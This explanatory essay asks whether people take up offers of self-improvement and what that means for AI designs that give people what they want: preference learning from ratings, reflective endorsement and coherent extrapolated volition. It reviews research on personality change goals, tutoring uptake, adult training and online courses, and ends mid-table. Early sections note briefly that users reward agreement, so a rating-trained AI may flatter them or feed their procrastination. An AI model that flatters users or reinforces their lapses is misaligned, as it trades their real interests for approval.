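# Do people choose self-improvement when it is offered, and what follows for AI designed to give people what they want?

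## Why would an AI design depend on whether people want to improve themselves?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence do what is good for people, or at least what people intend. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide what "good for people" means. A common answer is to have the system give people what they want, rather than work from a list of goods. Some versions of this answer take "what they want" to mean what people ask for, while others take it to mean what people would ask for if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be.

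Every version of this design is more promising if people want to improve themselves. Self-improvement here means a lasting gain in a person's knowledge, skill, judgement, self-control or character, though people can dispute whether a given change is a gain. If most people want such gains and take them when they can, an AI that gives them what they want will leave them more capable, and their later wants will be better guides for the AI. Otherwise, the AI may give them what they want and still leave them unchanged or worse off.

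### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a story to distinguish two senses of wanting. A man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*. Fred's *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

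Giving Fred box A grants his request but doesn't help him, because the diamond is in the other box. Yudkowsky explains the failure in four ways: Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other one; he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named box A only as his guess; and knowing a single fact would have changed his choice. These four tests agree about the boxes, but they can give different answers when someone is choosing what sort of person to become. For example, someone who skips a course may never regret it, because they never learned what it would have taught them.

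A helper who knows which box holds the diamond still has to decide how to help Fred. Yudkowsky's list of options includes advising Fred, opening both boxes, handing over box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower, secretly moving the diamond, and letting Fred lose so that he takes more care next time. Only the last is meant to make Fred better at choosing, and it leaves him without the diamond.

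Yudkowsky calls box B a short-distance estimate of what Fred wants, because Fred would agree at once if someone told him the facts. At medium distance, Fred would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious to him. At long distance, the wishes of his better-informed self would baffle him. Most substantial self-improvement lies beyond the short distance. For example, a person who has never studied statistics cannot easily picture thinking with it.

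### Three kinds of design

A *choice-based design* uses people's requests, choices or ratings as the measure of what is good for them. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) describes as the dominant way of fitting AI to human values. Raters compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. This approach assumes that people, at least on average, pick what is good for them. Such an AI will help a student understand calculus if students ask for explanations or rate them above bare answers, but it will supply finished homework if students prefer that.

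*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users might prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, but gives no figures on how many do. According to Kazeev and Phan, users say they highly value an honest AI but then reward agreement when they rate its answers. Economists call what people say they want their *stated preference*, and what their choices are taken to show they want their *revealed preference*. When the two differ, a choice-based design that learns from ratings follows the revealed preference.

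Other designs aim at *reflective endorsement*, a person's approval of a choice, habit or wish after thinking it over. Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting users authorise an AI to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. They compare this to hiring a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement the client wants and whose advice the client can still turn down.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied much of the vocabulary for this idea in 1971. As lecture notes from Pomona College define his terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. His "wanton" may have the same craving, and even a conflicting desire to abstain, but does not care which one he acts on. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the more everyday example of wanting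 to want to concentrate on one's work.

Frankfurt also distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions, which are desires that some first-order desire should govern what one does. (Yudkowsky uses "volition" more broadly.) A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand his patients, without ever wanting the craving to move him to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Some people who wish they were studious may likewise want to feel drawn to books without particularly wanting that desire to determine how they spend an evening.

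A design that aims at reflective endorsement therefore works only if people have second-order desires for improvement, want those desires to prevail, and opt in to the system. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some users will prefer a system that simply follows instructions. Take-up, meaning how many people use what they are offered and how much they use it, is therefore a question for the AI itself as well as for the improvement it encourages. People who never choose an evening class may also not choose an AI that would urge them to attend one.

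Even Kazeev and Phan, who reject human preferences as the target, still partly rely on the premise. They want developers to hold AI to a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever raters reward. But they defend this standard partly by arguing that it expresses what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI far more powerful than a chatbot. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought more and had more of the character they wish they had. It would then act on the wishes those estimates have in common. CEV does not require people to choose self-improvement when it is offered, because nobody has to opt in. But the estimate starts from people's current wishes, which must include some wish to be better.

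### The formula for coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in what he calls "poetic terms", as what humanity would wish for if we all "knew more, thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would rely on this estimate where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes are compatible. People would also have a say in the method, since their wishes are to be extrapolated and interpreted as they would want.

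*Knew more* covers the case of the boxes, where Fred would make a different request if his belief about the diamond were correct. *Thought faster* also covers thinking for longer and thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. *Had grown up farther together* means that the AI has to estimate how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder, rather than model each person as if they had reached their views alone.

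The clause about convergence concerns choices that humanity has not yet made. Where estimates of what people would want vary widely, the AI should keep options open and wait. A page on the web forum LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that nothing guarantees a coherent result, and that the AI should act only on the coherent parts. The clause about coherence takes into account how strong and settled wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to block an action than to start one. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* lets people exclude some of their own desires from the estimate, so the AI checks whether a person wants a desire to count before including it. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows the whole procedure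 to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

The remaining clause, *were more the people we wished we were*, contains the premise about self-improvement. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a darker story about Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years, and that a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

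The outcome in this story depends largely on Fred's hope of becoming someone else, which he had before the AI arrived, and not on knowledge alone. Yudkowsky stresses this point elsewhere in the paper, where he explains why the AI cannot simply start from a wiser Fred. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self." If Fred had no wish to hate less, this clause would give the AI no reason to discount his hatred, although more knowledge or more thought might still change his mind.

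A later restatement of CEV, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, replaces the clause about the character people wish they had with one about perfect self-knowledge and better self-control or ability to change oneself. This probably does little to make CEV less dependent on what people wish to become, because a person with perfect self-control and no wish to learn statistics will not learn statistics. Arbital also notes that greater self-control leaves open which parts of a person ought to control the others.

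### What if only a few people wish to be better?

Yudkowsky himself considered the possibility that only a few people wish they were better, in a sense strong enough for the extrapolation to get past their nastiness. He thought it unlikely that most of humanity has no such wish, and the yearning seemed "culturally universal" to him, but he called this "worthless reasoning" because it rested only on intuition. He also thought his evidence was biased, because history books seldom record interviews with ordinary or below-average people.

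The outcome depends heavily on whether this guess is right. Yudkowsky asks what would follow if only 20 per cent of people were nice, or would become so under extrapolation. Selfishness would keep the other 80 per cent from choosing a future that was terrible for themselves, but they could still allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, or vote to exclude the kinder minority altogether. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. He would let programmers switch off a running CEV, or appoint one person, a "Last Judge", to inspect the predicted outcome and say yes or no. He would not let them adjust it to prevent such an outcome, because that would amount to taking over the world.

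Arbital returns to the same worry under the heading of "selfish bastards" and adds a more elaborate check. The AI would also estimate what the project's contributors would want, and use that estimate to accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would disregard everyone else if they held unchecked power. It would then check the new result against the same estimate, and shut down if that result was rejected too. This procedure would limit the damage if few people wish to improve themselves, but it would not give people that wish.

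The passage is about *moral* improvement, but most of the available evidence is about other kinds. People can long to speak Spanish and have no interest in becoming kinder, so enrolment in free courses, the use of drugs that promise a sharper mind, and students' requests to an AI tutor are only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's guess. They bear directly on the wider premise he shares with other designers, that people wish to be more than they are and that the wish has some force. They are better grounds than intuition, provided we can tell what a refusal means.

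### What a refused offer shows

Suppose a public library offers its members a free statistics course, two evenings a week for ten weeks, and hardly anyone enrols. The members may not want to know statistics. They may want to know it but be unwilling to give up twenty evenings, or doubt that the course would teach them much or that the knowledge would be useful. Or they may want the course and think it worth the time, but still fail to act because they put off the form, forget the deadline, or stay home on the night of a class.

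Each reading has different consequences for an AI. If members do not want to learn statistics, a choice-based AI that never teaches them any is giving them what they want, and a design based on what people endorse on reflection has no wish to learn that it could act on. CEV might still lead to the improvement, but only by predicting that members would want it if they were better informed, and whether anyone could trust such a prediction is a separate dispute. If cost or doubt keeps people away, cheaper and better teaching should bring them in, and a choice-based AI could supply it on request. Choice-based designs are in trouble if people want to learn but fail to act, because an AI that learns from behaviour will treat each evening on the sofa as a preference and help people spend more evenings that way.

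Enrolment figures cannot separate the three, for reasons given in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008). The paper defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions. These can differ from the person's normative preferences, which reflect their actual interests. The paper lists five conditions that make a mismatch more likely: people accept a default without choosing, the choice is complex, they have little experience of it, someone is marketing to them, or costs and benefits fall at different times. The library's offer meets at least three of these, because ignoring an email is a passive choice, a beginner has no experience by which to judge the course, and the effort comes months before the benefit.

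Further evidence can pull the readings apart. The table sets out roughly what each would lead one to expect at the library.

| What the library does | If members do not want the improvement | If cost or doubt keeps them away | If they want it and fail to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in private whether they would like to know statistics if it took no effort | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
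| Pays for childcare, shortens the course, or shows that past students gained from it | Little change | Attendance rises | Attendance may rise a little |
| Sends reminders, fills in the form for them, or asks for a yes or no by Friday | Little change, or a plain no | Little change, or a plain no | Enrolment rises |
| Offers places for next term instead of tonight | Few book | Few book | Many book, and many of them stay away |
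| Asks a year later how they feel about having missed it | No regret | Little regret, given what they did instead | Regret |

Most of the examples that Beshears and colleagues discuss come from retirement saving, which shows how such tests work in practice. At four American companies, between 25 and 43 per cent of employees had joined the savings plan six months after they were hired, when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, the figure was 86 to 96 per cent. Someone inferring preferences from behaviour would conclude that most workers did not want to save under the first system, but that nearly all did under the second. Employers have also tried removing the default and requiring new staff to state a choice within 30 days. About 95 per cent did so, and enrolment was between the levels under the other two systems, slightly closer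 to the automatic one. So many of the employees who did not enrol under the first system had not made a considered decision to stay out.

Saving through an automatic deduction is only partly comparable to taking a course. Once an employer has set up the deduction, a worker can save without doing anything, but learning statistics takes effort. Automatic enrolment in an evening class might sign up many people who never attend, so attendance is a better measure than enrolment, and what people know at the end is better still.

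What people say about themselves needs similar care. At one company, two-thirds of those who answered a survey said that they were saving too little, and a third of these planned to raise their contributions within two months. Almost none did. They may have failed to act on a real wish to save more, or they may only have been giving polite answers. The evidence from American smokers is stronger. In figures that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70 per cent said that they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year and then started again. Trying to quit takes effort, so those who tried did want to quit. Similarly, the library can learn more from members who came to two classes and then stopped coming than from those who ticked "interested" on a form.

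Experience and information also help distinguish mistakes from preferences. New credit-card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees are mistakes rather than a taste for paying late. Likewise, people who have taken one course are better judges of whether to take another, although those who finished are probably the ones whom courses suit. Information can fail as a test. When researchers used a two-page survey to teach workers about the matching money they were losing by not saving, non-participants still did not enrol. So if a leaflet about the value of statistics did not change people's choices, doubts about that value may still have played a part.

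Without evidence of this kind, each side can explain any refusal in a way that fits its existing view. When people don't take a class, someone convinced that people long to improve will blame procrastination, and a sceptic will blame indifference. Real groups of refusers surely include people who are indifferent, people who are too busy and people who are procrastinating. One person may also have different reasons for different subjects, such as no interest in grammar, no time for statistics and a plan to learn Spanish that they keep putting off.

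Many of these refusals are reasonable. The library's course is free, but it takes twenty evenings that a member might otherwise spend on children, sleep, a choir or a second job. Some of those other uses are themselves improvements, though enrolment records won't show them. People who doubt a course may also be right. Yudkowsky was interested in what people would want if they were wiser, but he thought ordinary people should not press their estimates of this on one another. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, "that settles it". Beshears and colleagues reach a similar view about governments. They think officials may offer advice that people are free to ignore when the various measures of someone's interests agree, but should leave the choice alone when the measures conflict.

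## What do people say they would change about themselves?

The most direct way to learn whether people want to improve is to ask them before offering anything. Psychologists have asked about personality more than about knowledge or skill. Most of their surveys use the "big five", a standard set of broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. A *change goal* is a person's stated wish to have more or less of one of these traits.

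The psychologists Hudson and Roberts developed a common measure of change goals in 2014. As *Exploring Personality Goal Motives* describes it, people read statements such as "I want to be someone who is more talkative" and respond on a scale from "much less than I currently am" to "much more than I currently am".

When researchers ask people about each of the Big Five personality traits, most say they want to increase it. Hudson and Fraley (2016), in *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?*, surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70. At every age, at least 78 per cent wanted to increase each trait. Older people were slightly less likely to want an increase, and wanted slightly smaller ones.

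Some of these wishes are only partly about self-improvement. Emotional stability is roughly the absence of bad feelings, so people who want more of it may want to suffer less rather than to improve their skills or character. Wanting to be more conscientious, which means more orderly, diligent and reliable, is closer to the kind of self-improvement that AI designers are counting on.

A rating scale also makes it very easy to wish for change. Marking "more" takes no effort, the admirable end of the scale is obvious, and an item may suggest a wish the person did not have before reading it. Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues (2021), in *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?*, warn that such scales may overstate how many people are pursuing change. They instead asked 13,278 college students in 56 countries and regions whether they were currently trying to change any aspect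 of their personality, and those who said yes had to name it in their own words.

About 60 per cent of students said they were currently trying to change themselves. The figure was 82 per cent in Thailand, 49 per cent in the United States and only 21 per cent in Kenya, so in some countries most students were not trying to change. The rating-scale figures were higher. Some of that gap may be exaggeration, but some may come from students who want to change and are not currently trying to. Still, 60 per cent is probably the better guide to how many students want to change enough to act on it. We don't know whether it holds for older people or for those who never went to college.

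Among the students who named an aim, 30 per cent wanted more emotional stability, 20 per cent more conscientiousness, 16 per cent more extraversion and 14 per cent more agreeableness. Over half of those working on conscientiousness wanted to be more productive, and their answers included "Motivation to study" and procrastinating less. These are good examples of second-order desires, because the students want to want to work. Greater openness, the trait that includes intellectual curiosity, accounted for less than 2 per cent of answers, as did honesty and humility. The researchers counted only the first aim each student gave, so these figures show what came to mind first and leave out any other changes the students wanted.

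### Why do moral traits come low on the list?

Few students in the survey were trying to become more honest, and *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (Sun and Goodwin, 2020) found a similar pattern. In that study, 800 people rated their own traits and reported how much they wanted to change each one, and 958 people who knew them well answered the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in the participants' morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

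The difference is starkest when people have to set priorities. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports results for one of two groups of participants, who picked the three changes they most wanted. In this group, 48 per cent chose becoming less anxious and 44 per cent becoming less depressed, while only 9 per cent chose becoming more compassionate and 3 per cent becoming more moral in general.

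Sun and Goodwin found that people wanted to change moral traits less than other traits, even after controlling for their current levels of each trait, so the gap doesn't seem to be only because most people think they are already honest and see less to fix. People who rated themselves as unsociable generally wanted to be more sociable, but the link between a low self-rating and wanting to improve was weaker for moral traits.

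People might also hide their moral wishes because admitting to them means admitting to a fault. Informants had no such reason to hold back, yet they ranked the changes in much the same way and wanted less change overall than the participants did. However, the participants chose their own informants, so they are unlikely to have included people who had suffered from their dishonesty, and those people might have ranked the changes differently.

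Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, found the same pattern in larger samples with older participants, and had a better explanation for it. They asked about 24 "character strengths", such as kindness, bravery and love of learning. One sample was 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online programme to increase their well-being, and the other was 6,787 English speakers visiting a website about character. On average, both groups wanted more of all 24 strengths. But they wanted to increase their honesty, kindness, fairness and humility less than most of the other strengths, and the same was true of judgement and prudence.

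When Gander and Wagner tested each explanation separately, people were less keen to increase strengths more closely associated with being a moral person. But those strengths also tended to have weaker links with well-being, and when the analysis included both factors, only the link with well-being still predicted what people wanted. In the English-speaking sample, the best predictor apart from people's existing levels was how much they thought a strength contributes to well-being. On this account, people want whatever they expect to make them happier rather than avoiding moral improvement as such, and they expect less happiness from honesty than from hope or energy.

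About a thousand of the German speakers then each chose one strength to work on for eight weeks, from the five they had most wanted to increase. If they had chosen at random among all 24 strengths, about 4 per cent would have picked each one. Self-regulation was the most common choice, at 16 per cent, followed by zest at 14 per cent and hope at 12 per cent. About 1 per cent chose kindness, and even fewer chose fairness.

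The popularity of self-regulation is encouraging for designs that aim at what people endorse on reflection, because someone who wants more self-control wants some of their desires to prevail over others. Only about 1 per cent chose love of learning. This is weak evidence against expecting people to seek out education for its own sake, because the participants had volunteered for a programme about well-being, nearly two-thirds of them already had degrees, and someone can want to learn a subject such as statistics without wanting a greater love of learning.

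Berman and Sun (2025), in *What's In It for Me?*, tested the rival explanations in four studies of people in the UK. They ruled out explanations based on whether people see moral traits as harder to change and how central people think those traits are to who they are. Two beliefs did explain the pattern. People thought they were already highly moral, and they thought other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals. The first belief can be reconciled with Sun and Goodwin's result if thinking well of oneself accounts for only part of the gap.

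Participants did not believe that becoming more moral would make them worse off. According to London Business School's article *What's in it for me?*, the first experiment defined morality partly as self-sacrifice. The researchers suspected that this put people off, so they removed self-sacrifice from the definition in the next experiment. Participants still expected larger gains from changes with less moral relevance. So people seem willing to become more moral, but rarely make it their priority.

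For an earlier paper, *How and why people want to be more moral* (2023), Sun and four colleagues asked 1,818 people across two studies to describe one change that would make them more moral, then asked about their reasons for making it. People most often wanted to be more compassionate. The best predictor of how motivated they felt was how much they expected the change to benefit their own well-being. In Washington University in St. Louis' interview *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, Sun says nearly half of respondents were most motivated to improve for their own sake and 16 per cent for their immediate family's. Respondents expected becoming more honest to bring fewer benefits, both to themselves and to others, than other changes would.

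These studies asked everyone to name a moral change, so they cannot show how many people would have thought of one unprompted. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* points out that the studies also did not ask about changes people were already trying to make.

The surveys support a weak version of Yudkowsky's guess about the wish to be better, since people on average want at least a little more of every good trait that researchers have asked about. But CEV would start from people who mostly wish to be calmer, livelier and more productive. Better information might not change this much. If honesty contributes less than hope to a person's own happiness, as Gander and Wagner's correlations suggest, learning this would give people no selfish reason to rank honesty higher.

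### Do the wishes lead to change?

Some people spend money on trying to change themselves. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that Americans spend more than $10 billion a year on self-help books and programmes. Sales figures do not measure how many buyers follow the advice or whether it works for them.

*Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) pools 12 studies, with 2,238 participants, that measured people's change goals and then measured their traits repeatedly. People with strong change goals tended to change in the direction they wanted. Over 16 weeks, their extraversion and emotional stability grew by about 0.16 standard deviations more than those of people with average goals. For agreeableness and openness, the difference was about 0.05. A gain of 0.16 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100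 people past about six of them, and a gain of 0.05 would move them past about two.

Small gains over sixteen weeks could add up if they continued, but the evidence on longer periods is less encouraging. Hudson and colleagues mention a study by Robinson and others in which change goals did not predict growth over a year. In *You can't always get what you want*, Lücke, Quintus and colleagues also say the earlier evidence is mixed on whether people achieve these goals. The measures are mostly self-reports, and someone who badly wants to be outgoing may start to describe themselves that way a little before their friends would.

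Hudson and colleagues asked whether wanting to change is enough or whether people have to act on it. They followed 377 students on personality psychology courses at two American universities for 15 weeks. The students took part for course credit and began by naming the traits they wanted to work on. Emotional stability was the most popular, with 60 per cent, and agreeableness the least, with 19 per cent. Each week the students accepted one to four "challenges" from a list for those traits, and a week later they reported how often they had done them. Some challenges were easy, such as tidying the icons on a phone, while others involved introducing oneself to a stranger or volunteering to lead a project.

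Students reported completing 79 per cent of the challenges they accepted at least once. By contrast, the employees in the last section who planned to raise their pension contributions almost never did. The challenges were small and specific, the students chose them, and the website sent reminders. But everyone had to accept at least one challenge a week, and nobody checked the reports. Only 115 of the 377 students provided data in the final week, and the more conscientious ones tended to stay longer.

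Students who completed more challenges tended to grow more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The link was unclear for agreeableness and absent for openness. A student who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to gain about 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, while one who completed none could expect a slight decline. Naming a trait as something to work on did not reliably predict growth in it after accounting for completed challenges.

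Among students who completed the same number of challenges, those who had accepted more, and so left more undone, tended to decline on every trait except openness. Hudson and colleagues suggest that these students may have concluded from repeated failure that they were less outgoing or less organised than they had thought. Alternatively, accepting a challenge may have felt like progress and weakened their motivation to do anything more. If either explanation is right, people who accept an offer of self-improvement and then neglect it could end up worse off than if they had never received it.

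This result calls for caution because nobody assigned students at random to accept or complete more challenges. Whatever kept some of them from completing challenges, such as a bad semester, may also have lowered their ratings of themselves. The numbers of challenges accepted and completed were also very closely correlated (0.83 to 0.94, depending on the trait), so the estimate relies heavily on the fairly few students who accepted many and completed few. Without the adjustment for completed challenges, accepting more challenges predicted a decline only in openness.

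*Volitional personality trait change*, by Hudson and Fraley, reports two randomised experiments, each lasting 16 weeks, in which some students set themselves weekly goals. One version of the programme, in which participants often wrote vague goals such as "be more social", did not work. The other version trained people to plan when and how they would act, and by their own account it helped them change in the ways they wanted. Planning help should do little for people who don't care about changing, so its success suggests that some of those who fail to improve do want to, but struggle to act.

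People's reasons for wanting a change may also affect whether they persist. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, a year-long study, found that American adults set New Year's resolutions as a means to some further end, but whether they kept them depended more on how worthwhile they found the pursuit in itself. The same was true of adults in China. A person who wants to know statistics only to get a better job may therefore be sincere but still unlikely to finish the course.

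Recent work has begun to address earlier studies' reliance on students and questionnaires. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) studied 165 adults aged 19 to 78 who took an eight-week course in handling stress and dealing with other people. The older participants changed as much as the younger ones and engaged more with the course. Participants reported becoming more emotionally stable and more extraverted. The researchers also used an indirect test, which measures how readily people associate themselves with a trait and is harder to slant towards a flattering answer. It showed a change in extraversion but not in emotional stability, the trait people most often say they want to improve.

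This analysis did not compare participants with people who had not taken the course, although the project had a waiting-list group. In their review of the field, *Volitional Personality Development*, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) call for trials that compare such courses with an alternative activity, follow people for longer, and check self-reports against participants' behaviour and the views of people who know them.

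## How many people take up education when it is free or cheap?

Accepting an offer of teaching can take many evenings, much longer than saying yes in a survey about self-improvement. *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2025) studied an offer that required little from students except time and effort. In spring 2021, Aspire Public Schools, a network of publicly funded but privately run schools in California, gave its 7,000 middle and high school students free access to human tutors. Students could log in at any hour from a school-provided device, ask for help in any core subject, and work through the problem with a tutor by text chat and on a shared whiteboard.

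### Who logs on to a free tutor?

Without extra encouragement, only 19 per cent of students ever logged on. According to the supplementary tables to *The inequity of opt-in educational resources*, 12 per cent of students who had failed a course the previous autumn logged on, compared with 23 per cent of those who had passed everything. Girls were more likely to log on than boys (23 per cent against 15). Family poverty, measured by eligibility for subsidised school lunches, made almost no difference.

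Students who logged on typically had no more than four sessions in the whole term, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Only 26 of the 7,000 students used the service three or more times a week, the rate experts recommend, although one student logged on 168 times. An AI that inferred students' wishes from these log-ins would treat the failing students as the least interested in help.

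The researchers also ran a randomised trial with 4,763 of the students to see whether encouragement would change their behaviour. They sent messages about the tutoring to students in one group, parents in a second, and both students and parents in a third. A fourth group received nothing extra. The messages included reminders, appeals to what other students were doing, and arguments for the value of the subject.

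Messages to students alone had no effect. Messages to parents alone raised the share of students who logged on by about 6 percentage points, and messages to both raised it by about 9 points, to 27 per cent. That is 46 per cent more users than in the group that received nothing. Among students who had failed a course, only messages to both clearly raised use, by 14 points. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* reports that this made them as likely to log on as their classmates. The study examined several subgroups, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

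So parents were choosing as well as students. Some students logged on because a parent wanted them to. Others may have already wanted help but acted on it only after a parent asked. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because a reminder from a parent is also a form of pressure. Either way, a system that responded only to the students' own requests would have missed the parents' influence, which made a difference.

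A refusal could mean that people do not want the improvement, that cost or doubt keeps them away, or that they want it but fail to act. Indifference fits much of this evidence. Almost three-quarters of students stayed away even when the researchers wrote to the whole family. Forgetting fits less well, because reminders to students should have helped if that were the cause. But the researchers contacted students by post and email, and parents by post and text message, so perhaps many students never read their reminders.

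Although the tutoring was free, its other demands may also have kept students away. A student has to give up time, admit to a stranger that they are lost, and understand the material well enough to ask a useful question. The last two are probably harder for someone who is failing, which may partly explain why those students came less often.

Students who doubted that the tutoring would help them may have been right. Of the students in the joint-message group, 59 per cent passed all their courses, compared with 55 per cent of those who received no messages, but average grades were no higher. The researchers take the difference in passing as a sign that the tutoring worked. But the messages brought in only about 9 extra users for every 100 students. If those users account for the whole 4-point gain, nearly half of them must have passed all their courses because of the tutoring, which seems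 a lot for a few chat sessions. Some of the gain may have come from heavier use by students who would have logged on anyway, or from parents who started asking about homework.

Schools have kept buying such services, and a later Hechinger Report article, *Schools keep buying online drop-in tutoring*, still identifies low uptake as the main problem. The kind of tutoring with the best record takes place during the school day, several times a week and with the same tutor, so students do not have to decide each time whether to attend. An optional AI tutor would be cheaper than a human one, but students would still have to choose to use it.

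### Do adults want more training?

Adults have more say than schoolchildren over how they spend their time, and most of them do little organised learning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed people aged 25 to 65 for its latest Survey of Adult Skills, in 2023. Its *Trends in Adult Learning* puts participation at about 40 per cent a year, ranging from 58 per cent in Finland and Norway to 13 per cent in Korea. Participation is flat or falling in many countries.

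This figure is a poor measure of how many people choose to improve themselves. Most of the learning happens at work and during working hours, often because an employer has arranged it. Health and safety training is the most common type of job-related course. Of job-related courses outside formal education, 42 per cent last a day or less, and only about 18 per cent last more than a week. But the figure also leaves out people who teach themselves from books or videos.

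The survey also asked people whether they had wanted to take part, or to do more than they did. The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* reports the answers for job-related courses. About 60 per cent of adults had taken no such course in the previous year. Roughly four in five of them, or about 49 per cent of all adults, said they had not wanted to. The rest, 11 per cent of all adults, had wanted to take one. Another 13 per cent of all adults had taken a course and wanted more.

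This is weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears, because the question was about training for work. Someone with no interest in a spreadsheet course might still want to learn Spanish. The OECD also argues that a lack of interest often has deeper causes, such as bad experiences of education or courses that have little to do with the jobs available. If so, some of the people who said they did not want training doubted that it would do them any good. The survey figures don't show how many would change their minds if the courses were better.

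Among those who wanted training and could not get it, 48 per cent gave lack of time because of work or family as the main reason. Another 14 per cent could not find a suitable course, and 13 per cent named the cost. The OECD lists no reason like "I kept putting it off", so people who procrastinated would presumably have blamed a lack of time. The 48 per cent may therefore include some who had time for training but spent it on something else.

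As with the tutoring, people who already have more education take more of it. The OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?* reports that 26 per cent of adults with low literacy took part in learning, compared with 70 per cent of those with high literacy. In the 2023 survey, university graduates were twice as likely as people who had not finished secondary school to say that something had stopped them from taking a course they wanted. So an AI designed to give people what they want would probably give more teaching to people who are already well educated.

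### What happened when Singapore paid for courses?

If money were the main obstacle to education, many people would enrol when their courses were paid for. In 2020, Singapore gave every eligible citizen aged 25 and over a one-off credit of S$500 to spend on approved courses by the end of 2025. This was in addition to other credits under SkillsFuture, a national scheme.

Take-up of the credit was low for most of those five years. By June 2025, 28 per cent of people had used it, up only 2 percentage points in six months (Chan, *More than 70% of Singaporeans have yet to use SkillsFuture credit top-up*, 2025). The education ministry put the figure at about 30 per cent at the end of September (*Reasons for Low Take-Up Rate of $500 SkillsFuture Credit Top-Up*, 2025) and about 40 per cent by the time the credit expired (*Data on Profile of Persons with Forfeited SkillsFuture Credits*, 2026). So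 about a quarter of all users first used the credit in its last three months.

The approaching deadline did not make the courses better or cheaper, so many of the late users had probably wanted a course and been putting it off. This is the best evidence so far for a failure to act, but there are other explanations. An unspent credit kept its value until the last day, so it could make sense to wait for a useful course. Some people may also have bought a course they hardly wanted because they did not want to lose the money.

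Figures on how much people used what they bought would help to settle this, but nobody has published them. In 2024 and 2025, about 17 per cent of claims on the scheme's basic credits were for online subscriptions, most of them valid for up to a year. When a member of parliament asked how much people used these subscriptions, the Singapore Ministry of Education (2026) replied that the agency in charge was still discussing with providers how to share such data.

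About 60 per cent of those eligible let the credit lapse. The ministry says that some had already trained at their employer's expense, as about 241,000 people did in 2024, and that others had decided they did not need more training. It also acknowledges that training takes time away from work and family. These are all reasonable grounds for not using the credit. Take-up is higher over a longer period. SkillsFuture Singapore, the government agency that runs the scheme, reports in *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) that more than half of eligible Singaporeans in that age range have used at least some credit since 2015. Of the trainees who answered its survey in 2025, 73 per cent said that their training had improved their work to a large extent.

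### How many people finish a free online course?

Free online courses remove the fee for everyone, as well as the need to travel or follow a timetable. Universities began offering these "massive open online courses" (MOOCs) on a large scale in 2012. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, analysed every MOOC that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. Their data cover 5.6 million learners and 12.7 million registrations.

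On average, 52 per cent of the people who registered for a course never opened it. The table shows what percentage of those who did open it passed, with separate figures for people who said in a survey that they intended to finish and for people who paid to earn a certificate.

| Year | All who opened the course | Those who intended to finish | Those who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5 | 12 | 44 |
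| 2014–15 | 6 | 18 | 50 |
| 2015–16 | 4 | 16 | 50 |
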